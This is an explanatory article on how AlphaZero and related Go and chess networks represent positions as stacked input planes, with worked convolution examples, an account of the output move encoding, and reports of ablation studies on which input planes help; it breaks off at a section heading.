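# Board positions as stacked input planes in convolutional game-playing networks, and what their internal features track

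## What a convolutional game-playing network takes in and gives out

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which DeepMind presented in December 2017. It grew out of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had described that October. Both are built around a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of the game's result. A tree search uses these outputs to decide which lines of moves to explore. The network also works without the search, and researchers often study it that way. It is a convolutional network, a type that engineers developed for recognising images, and it receives the board in a similar form to an image, as a stack of grids that each line up with the board's squares.

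People who study such a network want to distinguish what its designers gave it from what it learned. AlphaZero's input includes the squares on which the knights stand, but not the squares those knights attack or the rule of thumb that a knight is worth three pawns. If numbers inside the network track attacks or piece values, they do so as a result of training. Earlier versions of AlphaGo received a few hand-engineered features along with the stones, while AlphaGo Zero, as DeepMind (2017) stressed, received only the black and white stones.

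### Planes

A plane is one grid of numbers the size of the board, holding a single kind of fact. Take a toy game on a 3×3 board with two types of piece, the player's own (O) and the enemy's (X):

```
Board      Own plane    Enemy plane
O . X      1 0 0        0 0 1
. O X      0 1 0        0 0 1
. . .      0 0 0        0 0 0
```

A 1 marks a square where such a piece stands. These 18 numbers are the network's whole input, and the top right entry of each plane always describes the top right square. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, compares the planes to the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph, with one layer for the white rooks, one for the white knights and so on. Klein also shows the problem with a more obvious choice, the line of text that chess players use to record a position. Moving a bishop from g2 to f3 leaves the position nearly the same, but it changes much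 of the text and only two entries in the bishop plane.

### One convolution by hand

A convolution makes a new grid out of the old ones. For each square it takes the 3×3 neighbourhood in every plane, multiplies each number there by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum at that square of the new grid. The weights stay the same wherever on the board the neighbourhood lies. One such set of weights is a filter. Here is a filter that detects "own piece here, enemy piece to the upper right", with a constant of −1:

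```
Weights on own plane    Weights on enemy plane
0 0 0                   0 0 1
0 1 0                   0 0 0
0 0 0                   0 0 0
```

On the centre square of the toy board there is an own piece with an enemy to its upper right, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The bottom middle square has an enemy to the upper right but no own piece, which gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The top left square does hold an own piece, but its upper right neighbour lies off the board. Zero padding, the usual remedy, treats everything beyond the edge as zeros, and the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The remaining six squares come out at −1. A last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero:

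```
Sums           After ReLU
 0 -1 -1       0 0 0
-1  1 -1       0 1 0
-1  0 -1       0 0 0
```

Padding keeps every grid as large as the board. Without it, only the centre square would have a full neighbourhood, and the 3×3 board would shrink to a single number. In Klein's example, a 6×6 image shrinks to 4×4 without padding.

The new grid is a channel, the internal counterpart of a plane, and each number in it is an activation. In a real network, training sets the weights, and each convolution has many filters. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, uses 256 filters per convolution, which produce 256 channels. The next convolution takes all 256 channels as input, so each of its filters has 9 × 256 = 2,304 weights. It can combine features that earlier filters have detected, such as "enemy piece to the upper right"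 and "own piece behind this one". Each convolution reaches only one square in every direction, so connecting the far ends of a board takes many of them.

### Residual blocks

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero arrange their convolutions in pairs, and each pair forms a residual block. If z stands for all the activations that enter a block, what leaves it is

z′ = ReLU(z + g(z)).

The function g consists of a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution, with a rescaling step called batch normalisation after each convolution. Because the sum includes z itself, a block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose that in the toy game the first two channels hold the own and enemy pieces and a third is empty. If g is zero in the first two channels and holds the contact pattern in the third, the block keeps the pieces and adds the contact pattern in the empty channel. If g is zero everywhere,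 the block changes nothing. Klein gives this as the motive for the design, since it is surprisingly hard to train deep networks without such a shortcut to leave their input unchanged.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a chess network with twenty blocks. Each block outputs 256 channels of 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. Because of the copying, an activation in one block and its counterpart in the next typically respond to similar patterns. The designers know which input planes hold knights or castling rights, but the channels are unlabelled, so researchers have to investigate what a given one holds, such as channel 137 of block 9.

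### The two heads

After the last block the network splits into two output parts, the policy head and the value head.

The policy head gives a probability for each move. In Go, there is one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) arranges the output as a stack of planes, like the input. Each square on a plane stands for the square a piece moves from, and each of the 73 planes stands for a type of move: 56 for straight and diagonal moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. That makes 4,672 moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. Because this step happens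 outside the network, AlphaZero's legal play is not evidence that the network has learned the rules.

The value head predicts the game's result as a number between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and 1 (a win). In AlphaGo Zero, it first combines the 256 channels into one number per board point, and two more layers compute the prediction from these numbers.

Both heads take the same final activations as input. Silver and colleagues tested whether this sharing helps AlphaGo Zero by training one network with two heads and comparing it with two separate networks. The shared network predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately, and it raised playing strength by around 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The researchers attributed the gain partly to speed, but more to the pressure towards a common representation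 that serves several purposes. Features for choosing moves and features for predicting results are therefore unlikely to be neatly separated.

### Where the training targets come from

The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Before each move the tree search runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in AlphaZero's training. A simulation walks down the tree of possible moves, favouring those that the network rates as probable, that earlier simulations have seldom tried and that have led to good values so far. When it arrives at a new position, the network evaluates that position and the search averages the value into every move along the path. The number of visits to each move then yields the search probabilities π, from which the program picks its move. Once the game has ended with result r (1, 0 or −1), the positions in it can serve as training examples.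 Training adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce

(r − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's forecast, p its move probabilities, and the sum runs over all moves. The first term pulls the forecast towards the result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. In short, the network learns to imitate, in a single pass, the result of a search that it does not itself run.

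Plaat (2020) points out in the textbook *Learning to Play* that, as a side benefit, the examples get harder only as the learner gets stronger, because the program always plays against itself.

The network imitates the search well, but not completely. In the AlphaGo Zero team's tournament, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the bare network, which simply played its most probable move, reached 3,055. The bare network's rating is still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. A network that plays this well without lookahead must have another way to get at least part of what others get by calculating, which is the reason to look for threats and captures among its activations.

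### Terms from Go and chess

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both at once. In a ladder, each attacking move leaves the fleeing group with one liberty and each escape brings it back to two, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. It ends in capture at the edge unless a defending stone is in the path. Human beginners learn ladders early, whereas AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. A ko is a shape in which the two sides could capture single stones back and forth indefinitely, so the rules forbid immediate recapture.

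In chess, a ply is one move by one player. Material is the total value of a side's pieces. Castling moves the king and a rook in the same turn, and is allowed only if neither has moved before. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next ply. Both rules depend on earlier moves, which the current arrangement of the pieces does not show.

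Go suits convolution better than chess does, as Silver and colleagues acknowledged in the AlphaZero paper. In Go, liberties depend on neighbouring points, and the same rules apply all over the board, just as a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere. In chess, by contrast, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can give checkmate from the far side of the board.

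### Present, readable, used

To say that a network "has" some piece of information can mean several things, and the toy game is enough to tell them apart. Let the concept be "somewhere on the board an own piece has an enemy to its upper right". (A concept, in this literature, is any function that assigns a number or a yes/no to a position.) It holds in A and B below and fails in C and D:

```
  A          B          C          D
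. . X      . . .      . . .      . . X
. O .      . . X      . O X      . . .
. . .      . O .      . . .      . O .
```

The input planes always determine whether the queen can be captured, so they contain that information before the network computes anything. McGrath and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which a step of computation can keep or lose information about the original input but cannot add any. Containing information is a weak property, though, because the information may be hard to read, as in a reversibly encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original.

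The network can change how easy the information is to read. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a concept. No weighted sum of the 18 input numbers can separate A and B from C and D, because A and B together contain exactly the same pieces on the same squares as C and D. The two pairs must therefore get the same total score, so A and B cannot both score above a threshold that C and D both miss. After the convolution, a probe can separate them by adding up the nine activations of the new channel, which gives 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. McGrath and colleagues describe the work of a network's layers in these terms, as making information available to a reader of limited computing power. What a probe finds also depends on how complex it is. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the worry that a complex probe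 may work out features that the network itself never uses, while *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss structure that a more flexible one would recover.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. If every later weight applied to the contact channel were zero, the probe would still score perfectly, but erasing the channel would not change any moves. McGrath and colleagues note that their own probes measure correlation, not causation. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the moves or the forecast change too. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another position, while steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept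 a consistent effect of steering as evidence that a representation influences behaviour. They do not accept it as an explanation of the mechanism, because an intervention can disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

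## The AlphaZero input, plane by plane

For a board N squares wide, AlphaZero's input is a stack of N×N×(MT + L) numbers. T is the history length, which is eight in every game, so the stack holds the current position and the seven before it. M is the number of planes that describe each of those positions. L is the number of planes that occur only once, for facts such as the right to castle. Silver and colleagues give these counts:

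| Planes | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own pieces | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Opponent's pieces | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Repetitions | – | 2 | 3 |
| Player's prisoners | – | – | 7 |
| Opponent's prisoners | – | – | 7 |
| Sum per position (M) | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| Colour to move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total move count | – | 1 | 1 |
| Castling rights | – | 4 | – |
| No-progress count | – | 1 | – |
| Sum of single planes (L) | 1 | 7 | 2 |
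| Total (8M + L) | 17 | 119 | 362 |

The paper's text lists the repetition count among the planes that occur once, but its table includes it for every position. The table must be right, because including the repetition count just once would give chess only 12×8 + 9 = 105 planes.

### What each plane is for

The piece planes work like those of the toy game, with one for each type of piece and side. This gives each type of piece its own weights in a filter. A single grid with a code number for each piece, say 1 for a pawn and 5 for a queen, would be smaller, but a filter would then count a queen as five pawns.

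Shogi has eight types of piece, six of which can promote, so AlphaZero uses 14 piece planes per side. A captured piece, or prisoner, changes sides, and its new owner may later drop it back onto the board. Until then it is not on any square, so a piece plane cannot show it. AlphaZero instead uses a separate plane for the number of prisoners of each type. If the player holds three pawns, every square of the "own pawns in hand" plane has the same number, which stands for three. Each side needs only seven of these planes, because a piece loses its promotion on capture and kings are never captured.

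A constant plane has the same number on every square, which makes that number available across the whole board from the start. Storing it on a single square would hold the same information, but a number in one corner would need many convolutions to reach the opposite corner. Some constant planes are binary, such as those for castling, and others hold a count. In chess, only two of the 119 planes hold counts (the total number of moves and the number of moves without progress). In shogi, 113 of the 362 do, nearly all of them for prisoners.

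Castling rights, which depend on earlier moves, take up four planes. Each side has one for castling kingside, towards the nearer rook, and one for castling queenside.

The repetition and no-progress planes concern draws. AlphaZero treats a chess game as drawn when a position occurs for the third time, or after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A side that is a rook ahead is normally winning, but its chances are much worse if the 50 moves are nearly up, and only the no-progress plane, which counts those moves, records the difference. Silver and colleagues don't say what each repetition plane holds. Chess has two, which would fit one plane marking a first occurrence and the other a second. The third occurrence ends the game, so it would need no plane. Shogi fits the same pattern, with three planes and a game that ends at the fourth occurrence.

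The paper doesn't explain why the input includes the total move count, but the training procedure suggests a reason. Training cuts off chess and shogi games that run too long and scores them as draws, so the number of moves already played has some bearing on the result. McGrath and colleagues set the limit at 512 plies in their training runs.

The Go input includes the colour plane because of komi, the points White receives to compensate for Black moving first. The other planes only distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's, so without the colour plane the input would not show which side gets the points. AlphaGo Zero, whose 17 planes AlphaZero reused for Go, fills this plane with ones if Black is to play and zeros if White is. Chess has no komi, and whether colour matters there depends on how the program orients the board.

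The history planes also originate in the rules of Go. After a capture in a ko, the preceding positions show whether the capture happened on the last move, which forbids recapture, or earlier, which may allow it. The current stones alone do not show this. Eight positions are not always enough, because the program also forbids longer cycles, which can extend beyond the history. The program still enforces the rule because it records the whole game outside the network.

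The chess input has no plane for en passant because the history planes supply that information. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black has just moved a pawn to d5. White may capture it en passant if it came from d7, but not if it came from d6. The current piece planes are the same in both cases, and so is the no-progress count, which any pawn move resets to zero. The difference appears in the planes for the previous position, where the pawn stands on d7 or d6.

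This contradicts McGrath and colleagues' remark that a history length of one, with 21 planes, fully captures the state. Their 21 planes include nothing for en passant, so the two cases could produce the same input. The omission probably matters little, because the situation is rare and the program works out the legal moves separately. But it is an exception to the principle that the input determines the answer to any question about the position, since no probe could tell from a single position in the stack whether en passant is possible.

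Including past positions may help the network for a reason unrelated to the rules. A 2025 reply to Hoffmann's forum question *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* quoted David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, as saying that recent moves show what a search much stronger than the bare network chose.

### A chess position in full

This example uses the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, where both sides have advanced their king's pawn two squares and White has brought out a knight. Black is to move, so Black's pieces go into the "own" planes and White's into the "opponent's" planes. The order of the planes doesn't affect what the network can learn, because each plane has its own weights. The numbering below puts the newest position first and otherwise follows McGrath and colleagues' order.

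| Planes | Content | Values here |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Black's king, queen, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns | 16 ones |
| 7–12 | White's pieces in the same order | 16 ones |
| 13–14 | Repetitions of the current position | none so far |
| 15–28 | The same 14 planes after 1…e5 | 32 ones for pieces |
| 29–42 | The same after 1.e4 | 32 ones for pieces |
| 43–56 | The same for the starting position | 32 ones for pieces |
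| 57–112 | Four positions before the game began | all zeros |
| 113 | Colour to move | constant for Black |
| 114–117 | Castling, two planes per side | all ones |
| 118 | No-progress count | 1 ply, scaled down |
| 119 | Total move count | 3 plies, scaled down |

The whole input has 119 × 64 = 7,616 numbers. The 96 piece planes account for 6,144 of them, but only 128 of those are ones. Nothing has been captured, so each of the four positions that have occurred contributes 32. The four castling planes each encode one yes/no fact, and all are filled with ones, for a total of 256, twice as many as in the piece planes. They are full even though bishops still prevent both sides from castling on this move. McGrath and colleagues describe them as showing whether a player can still castle, meaning that the right still exists.

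Here are three of the planes, with Black's side of the board at the bottom and the a-file on the left:

```
Own pawns           Enemy knights       Enemy knights
now                 now                 one ply ago
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
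0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The last move is easy to compute, although no input plane is labelled as such. If a knight has moved from g1 to f3, a filter with weight 1 on the current knight plane and −1 on the earlier one, both at the filter's centre square, gives 1 on f3, −1 on g1 and 0 everywhere else. After the ReLU, only the arrival square is nonzero. A channel that marks the last move would therefore be unremarkable in a trained network, since one convolution is enough to produce it.

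All eight positions in the stack use the viewpoint of the player to move now, even if the other player was to move at the time. When Black is to move, White's knights are therefore enemy knights in every filled position. After Black moves, the program swaps the own and enemy planes throughout the stack and turns the board around, so two successive positions of a game can be very different inputs to the network.

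A position from a puzzle book comes without a move history, so researchers who feed one to a network have to choose how to fill the history planes. lczerolens, a software library for examining the networks of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, offers several options, including leaving the seven earlier positions at zero and filling them with copies of the current one. Neither quite matches the games on which such a network trains. Zeros occur only in the first few moves of a game, and eight identical positions in a row never occur, because every move changes the board.

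Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design closely but has 112 input planes instead of 119. In the lczerolens code, each of the eight positions in the history has 13 planes (twelve for pieces and one for repetition), which makes 104. Another eight planes follow: four for castling, one for the colour, one for the no-progress count, one unused, and one full of ones, which helps the network detect the board's edge. There is no plane for the total move count. The no-progress count is not scaled, so after 30 quiet plies its plane contains 30 on every square, while the other planes contain zeros and ones.

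### Which way round the board goes

Silver and colleagues say that they orient the board to the perspective of the current player. In chess there are two ways of doing this. One is to mirror the ranks, so that Black's back rank comes to the bottom and every piece stays on its file. The other is to give the board a half-turn, as if walking round the table to sit behind Black's pieces, which reverses the files as well. These are the results for the position above, with White's pieces in capitals:

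```
Ranks mirrored        Half-turn
R N B Q K B . R       R . B K Q B N R
P P P P . P P P       P P P . P P P P
. . . . . N . .       . . N . . . . .
. . . . P . . .       . . . P . . . .
. . . . p . . .       . . . p . . . .
. . . . . . . .       . . . . . . . .
p p p p . p p p       p p p . p p p p
r n b q k b n r       r n b k q b n r
```

After the half-turn, Black's king stands in the fourth column from the left, where White's queen stands when White is to move. Kingside castling therefore moves the king to the left for Black and to the right for White.

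Mirroring suits the rules of chess better than a half-turn does. The rules stay the same if the players exchange colours and the ranks are mirrored, so everything a network learns about White's positions carries over to Black's. The colour plane is then redundant as far as the rules are concerned. With a half-turn, the network has to learn two versions of every pattern that involves castling or the usual places of the king and queen, and it needs the colour plane to tell them apart.

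McGrath and colleagues write that the program flips the board "horizontally and vertically" when Black is to move, which amounts to a half-turn. If so, the reason may be shogi, where each player starts with the bishop on the left and the rook on the right. A half-turn maps one side's starting pieces onto the other's, while mirroring the ranks would put rooks where bishops should be. A single procedure for both chess and shogi would have to favour one of them. This is a guess, though, and the original paper's wording fits either a half-turn or a mirroring of the ranks.

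Leela Chess Zero mirrors the ranks. For Black, the lczerolens code reverses the ranks in each plane, leaves the files unchanged, and converts moves the same way. In Balaz's thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) on the project's forum, the developer of a related engine likewise writes that with Black to move, the position "is first mirrored with colors flipped", and the move probabilities must then be flipped back.

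Anyone who draws a network's activations on a chessboard needs to know whether the program flips or rotates the board. If a channel responds to Black's king on its starting square, the wrong choice puts the response on the queen's starting square and suggests a quite different feature. lczerolens therefore has separate display settings for flipped and rotated boards.

The Go board doesn't need to be turned because the rules have no forward direction. The program takes the current player's viewpoint just by swapping the two sets of stone planes.

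### Moves as planes

Each of the 8×8×73 = 4,672 entries in the policy head's output for chess combines a starting square with a type of move. White's e2–e4 is the entry for e2 on the plane "two squares north". The type of piece comes from the input, so if a queen stood on e2, the same entry would mean that the queen moves to e4.

The 56 planes for straight and diagonal moves encode moves by queens, rooks, bishops, kings and pawns. They also cover castling, as a two-square sideways move by the king. The nine promotion planes cover promotion to a knight, bishop or rook by each of the pawn's three forward moves (straight ahead or capturing to either side). A pawn that reaches the last rank by a move in the 56 planes becomes a queen.

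Because the input is oriented to the player to move, the output is too. If the ranks are mirrored, Black's e7–e5 has the same output entry as White's e2–e4. If the board is given a half-turn instead, it has the entry for d2–d4. In the worked position, Black's most common reply is to move the knight from b8 to c6. Mirroring the ranks makes this a jump from b1, two squares up and one to the right, while a half-turn makes it a jump from g1, two up and one to the left, which belongs on a different output plane.

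Most of the 4,672 entries never correspond to a legal move, because they lead off the board. A knight on a1 has two jumps, but the stack has eight entries for it. On an empty board, a queen has 1,456 moves summed over all 64 starting squares, and a knight has 336. A pawn can move from the second-last rank to the last in 22 ways, each with three choices of lesser piece, which adds 66. The total is 1,858, the length of the move list that Leela Chess Zero uses. Its policy head produces a stack of planes and then picks out those 1,858 entries. In the position after 2.Nf3, Black has 29 legal moves.

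Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, with one output per move and no arrangement by squares. The final result was almost identical, though training was slightly slower. They give no figures, but the finding suggests that arranging the output in planes is convenient but not necessary. With a stack of planes, the network can use the same weights for a knight's jump from b1 and from g1. A flat list has separate weights for each, so the network has to learn the jump separately for every square, which it evidently can with tens of millions of training games. The paper adds that training worked well with many reasonable representations, but it reports no comparable test of a flat input.

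For shogi the stack is 9×9×139, which gives 11,259 possible moves. It has 64 planes for moves in a straight line and two for knight moves, since shogi knights only jump forwards. Another 66 planes cover the same moves when they end in promotion. The last seven are for drops, and their entries mark the square where the piece lands because a dropped piece has no starting square on the board. For Go, AlphaZero uses the same flat list of moves as AlphaGo Zero.

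The shogi input has 362 planes and the output has 139, but Plaat gives the input as 9×9×139. These numbers are easy to mix up, partly because 362 is also the number of moves in Go's output list.

### What the designers supplied

AlphaZero has a reputation for learning from nothing but the rules. Silver and colleagues are more precise and list the knowledge of the games that they built in:

1. The input and output consist of planes, so that the architecture of the network matches the grid of the board.
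2. The tree search has perfect knowledge of the rules. It uses them to work out the position after a series of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
3. The rules also determine the planes: castling, repetition and lack of progress in the input, and in the output the movement of the pieces, promotion and the drops of shogi.
4. The typical number of legal moves determines how much random noise the search adds to the move probabilities for the sake of exploration. The noise parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, where a player has the most moves to choose from.
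5. Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length, based on how long games typically last, count as draws. Overlong games of Go stop too, and the program scores them by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position.

According to the paper, AlphaZero uses no other knowledge of the games. But AlphaZero also removes illegal moves from its output, as the paper describes elsewhere, and this could be counted too because it depends on the rules.

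A Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero also took advantage of this. Its designers trained the network on all eight versions of each position and had the search pick one at random for every evaluation. AlphaZero does neither, even in Go, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere on the board, but it doesn't reuse them for rotated or reflected patterns, so AlphaZero's Go network has to learn from its games that a shape and its mirror image have the same value.

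The third item on the list matters most for judging what a network has learned. The output format encodes the geometry of the knight's jump in eight planes, but nothing in the format connects those planes with the input plane for knights, so any connection has to arise in the weights. Before training, the network is as likely to give a high probability to a knight's jump by a bishop as to one by a knight.

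## Comparison runs: which input planes make a difference

The most direct test of a plane is to train the same network with and without it and compare the results. Training takes a lot of compute, so researchers have published few such tests, and most of them changed something else at the same time. Nearly all the planes they tested can be computed from the board and the recent moves, so they give the network no new information. If such a plane makes a network stronger, it must be because the network would otherwise work out the same facts late, badly or in a way that makes it worse at something else.

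### Liberties, captures and ladders in Go

The original AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, presented, had separate policy and value networks. The policy network took 48 planes:

| Planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Own stones, enemy stones, empty points |
| 1 | Ones everywhere |
| 8 | Turns since the move at this point |
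| 8 | Liberties of the group at this point |
| 8 | Enemy stones that a move here would capture |
| 8 | Own stones that a move here would expose to capture |
| 8 | Liberties after a move here |
| 2 | Whether a move here wins a ladder, or escapes from one |
| 1 | Whether a move here is legal and doesn't fill an own eye |
| 1 | Zeros everywhere |

Each count takes up eight planes because the program splits it by value. For liberties, the first plane marks stones whose group has one liberty, the second those with two, and the eighth those with eight or more. Suppose three white stones in a row have a single liberty at point p, and Black is to move. All three stones have a 1 in the first liberty plane, and p has a 1 in the third capture plane. Without these planes, the network would have to trace the group from stone to stone and find that p is the only empty point next to it. The ladder planes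 spare the network even more computation, because the program plays out the chase to determine whether the stones are captured.

The researchers trained the policy network, a stack of 13 layers, to predict the moves of strong human players in 160,000 online games. Their headline result is an accuracy of 57.0% with all the planes, against 55.7% with only the board and the move history. But the first of these networks had 256 filters per layer and the second had 192, so the planes don't explain the whole difference. The paper's full results allow a fairer comparison, with 192 filters throughout. The last two columns below show how often each network beat the one with 48 planes, first when it chose moves alone and then as part of AlphaGo's search:

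| Planes | Content | Accuracy | Wins alone | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stones and ones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | Also history | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | Also liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | All | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the 36 planes beyond board and history add only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, but without them the network wins just 30% of its games, a deficit of nearly 150 Elo points. Adding only the liberty planes raises the share of wins without changing the accuracy, probably because they change only a few moves, but ones that decide whether a group survives. The percentages have no error margins, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

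Removing the 36 planes hurt performance about as much as removing a third of the filters. A network with all 48 planes but only 128 filters predicted 54.6% of moves and, playing on its own, won 36% of its games.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the derived planes and was far stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. It also introduced residual blocks and learned from self-play instead of human games, so its success shows that a network can play well without these planes, but they may still have helped the earlier versions.

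KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play as AlphaGo Zero does, brought several of them back. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists 18 planes:

| Planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Point is on the board |
| 2 | Own stones, enemy stones |
| 3 | Stones with one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | Ko forbids a move here |
| 5 | Locations of the last five moves |
| 3 | Stones that a ladder can capture: now, one turn ago, two turns ago |
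| 1 | A move here catches the enemy in a ladder |
| 2 | Own and enemy pass-alive areas |

A pass-alive area is one that a known algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. The history consists of five single points, whereas AlphaZero's consists of seven complete earlier positions.

KataGo also receives ten numbers about the game as a whole. Five record which of the last five moves were passes, two encode the ko rule in force, and one indicates whether the rules allow suicide. The other two give the komi and whether komi and board size together are odd or even, which matters in close games. AlphaZero would spread such numbers over constant planes. KataGo instead uses separate weights to convert them to one number per channel, which it adds to the first convolution's output at every point on the board. The effect is the same as with a constant plane, except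 near the edge, where part of the convolution's window falls on zero padding.

To measure what the Go-specific inputs contribute, Wu trained a version that received only the stones, the previous moves and the rules. After about two days of training it reached an Elo rating of 1168, while the full version reached 1329 with the same amount of computation. A gap of 161 points means the full version would win about 72% of games between the two. The reduced version needed roughly 1.55 times as much training as the full version to reach 1168.

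The same run also lacked two minor optimisations unrelated to the input. One forbids moves inside pass-alive territory once the players have passed several times, and the other slightly favours passing when playing on would not change the score. Both save computation by shortening games, so they may account for part of the factor of 1.55. The experiment also does not separate the effect of ladders from the effects of liberties or pass-alive areas.

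Other changes had effects of a similar size. KataGo's network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. Without these extra targets, training took 1.65 times as long. Wu concludes that game-specific inputs are still useful, even though AlphaZero succeeds without them.

The ladder planes make it harder to tell what KataGo has learned. When a forum user asked whether KataGo had learned to handle ladders or whether its author had built this in, Wu, writing as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, replied that the ladder plane is an input, but that the network still has to learn how to use it and how heavily to rely on it. A channel that marks doomed stones in KataGo may therefore be little more than a copy of an input plane, whereas AlphaGo Zero would have to learn this feature itself. The liberty planes provide less information. They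 stop at three liberties, so KataGo must learn to count the liberties of larger groups, and it sometimes misjudges such groups badly.

### Material and checks in chess

*Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (Czech, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest equivalent for chess. It starts from a 39-plane input that is already more compact than AlphaZero's. This input holds only one full position and records the last eight moves in 16 planes, with one plane for each move's origin square and one for its target square. It also has a plane for en passant and one for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

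The revised input has 52 planes. It leaves out the colour to move and the total move count, and adds fifteen others:

| New planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 2 | All own pieces, all enemy pieces |
| 1 | A chequerboard pattern |
| 5 | Difference in material, by type of piece |
| 5 | Own material, by type of piece |
| 1 | Whether the only bishops are two on opposite colours |
| 1 | Pieces that give check |

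The bishop plane concerns endings in which each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Neither bishop can challenge the other, and the game often ends in a draw even when one side is a pawn or two ahead.

The researchers trained each version three times on more than a million games between strong human players. The new planes alone added 97 ± 30 Elo points. In a separate experiment, changing the value head to predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss and the number of plies left in the game added 33 ± 19 points. The planes therefore account for about three quarters of the 130 points gained across the two experiments. With both changes, a network of AlphaZero's type gained up to 180 points. The extra 50 points are hard to attribute, because the separate experiments used a different convolutional design and 180 is the top of the range. Gains in two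 chess variants, crazyhouse and atomic chess, were smaller.

The new planes hardly affected the accuracy of move choices, which went from 58.63% to 58.67%, within the variation between runs. The value head's error fell from 0.4448 to 0.4371, a drop ten times as large as the variation between runs. Most of the new planes describe material, so it makes sense that they help the network judge positions. But removing the colour plane may also have contributed. Czech and colleagues removed it because White wins more often than Black, so the plane can bias a network towards White whatever the position.

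They also examined which planes the trained network relies on, using a method called integrated gradients. The method compares an input x with a neutral baseline b, in this case the average of all inputs in a test set. It moves from b to x in a straight line and keeps track of how strongly the value v responds to each input number on the way. The attribution of the i-th number is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂v/∂xᵢ along the line),

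and the attributions of all the numbers add up to v(x) − v(b). Averaged over many positions, the two planes for all own and all enemy pieces had the most influence among the new ones. The colour plane and the move history had little.

The king's plane also has a low average score, but the researchers warn that this may mislead, because a safe king and an exposed one push the value in opposite directions. The planes also overlap. A knight appears both in the knight plane and in the plane for all own pieces, and the network can split its weight between the two in many ways without changing its output. A high attribution therefore doesn't mean that the network would play worse without that plane.

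A small test on endings with opposite-coloured bishops used 20 positions whose correct result is known. In the 15 drawn positions, where the value should be 0, the average distance from 0 fell from 0.447 to 0.399. Czech and colleagues' position-by-position figures show the new network closer to 0 in eight of these and further away in seven, though they call this kind of improvement significant. In the five won positions, the average stayed the same. The new network also had the new value head, so even the modest improvement can't be credited to the planes alone. Adding a plane that marks this type of ending apparently doesn't teach a network how to evaluate it.

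### Past positions

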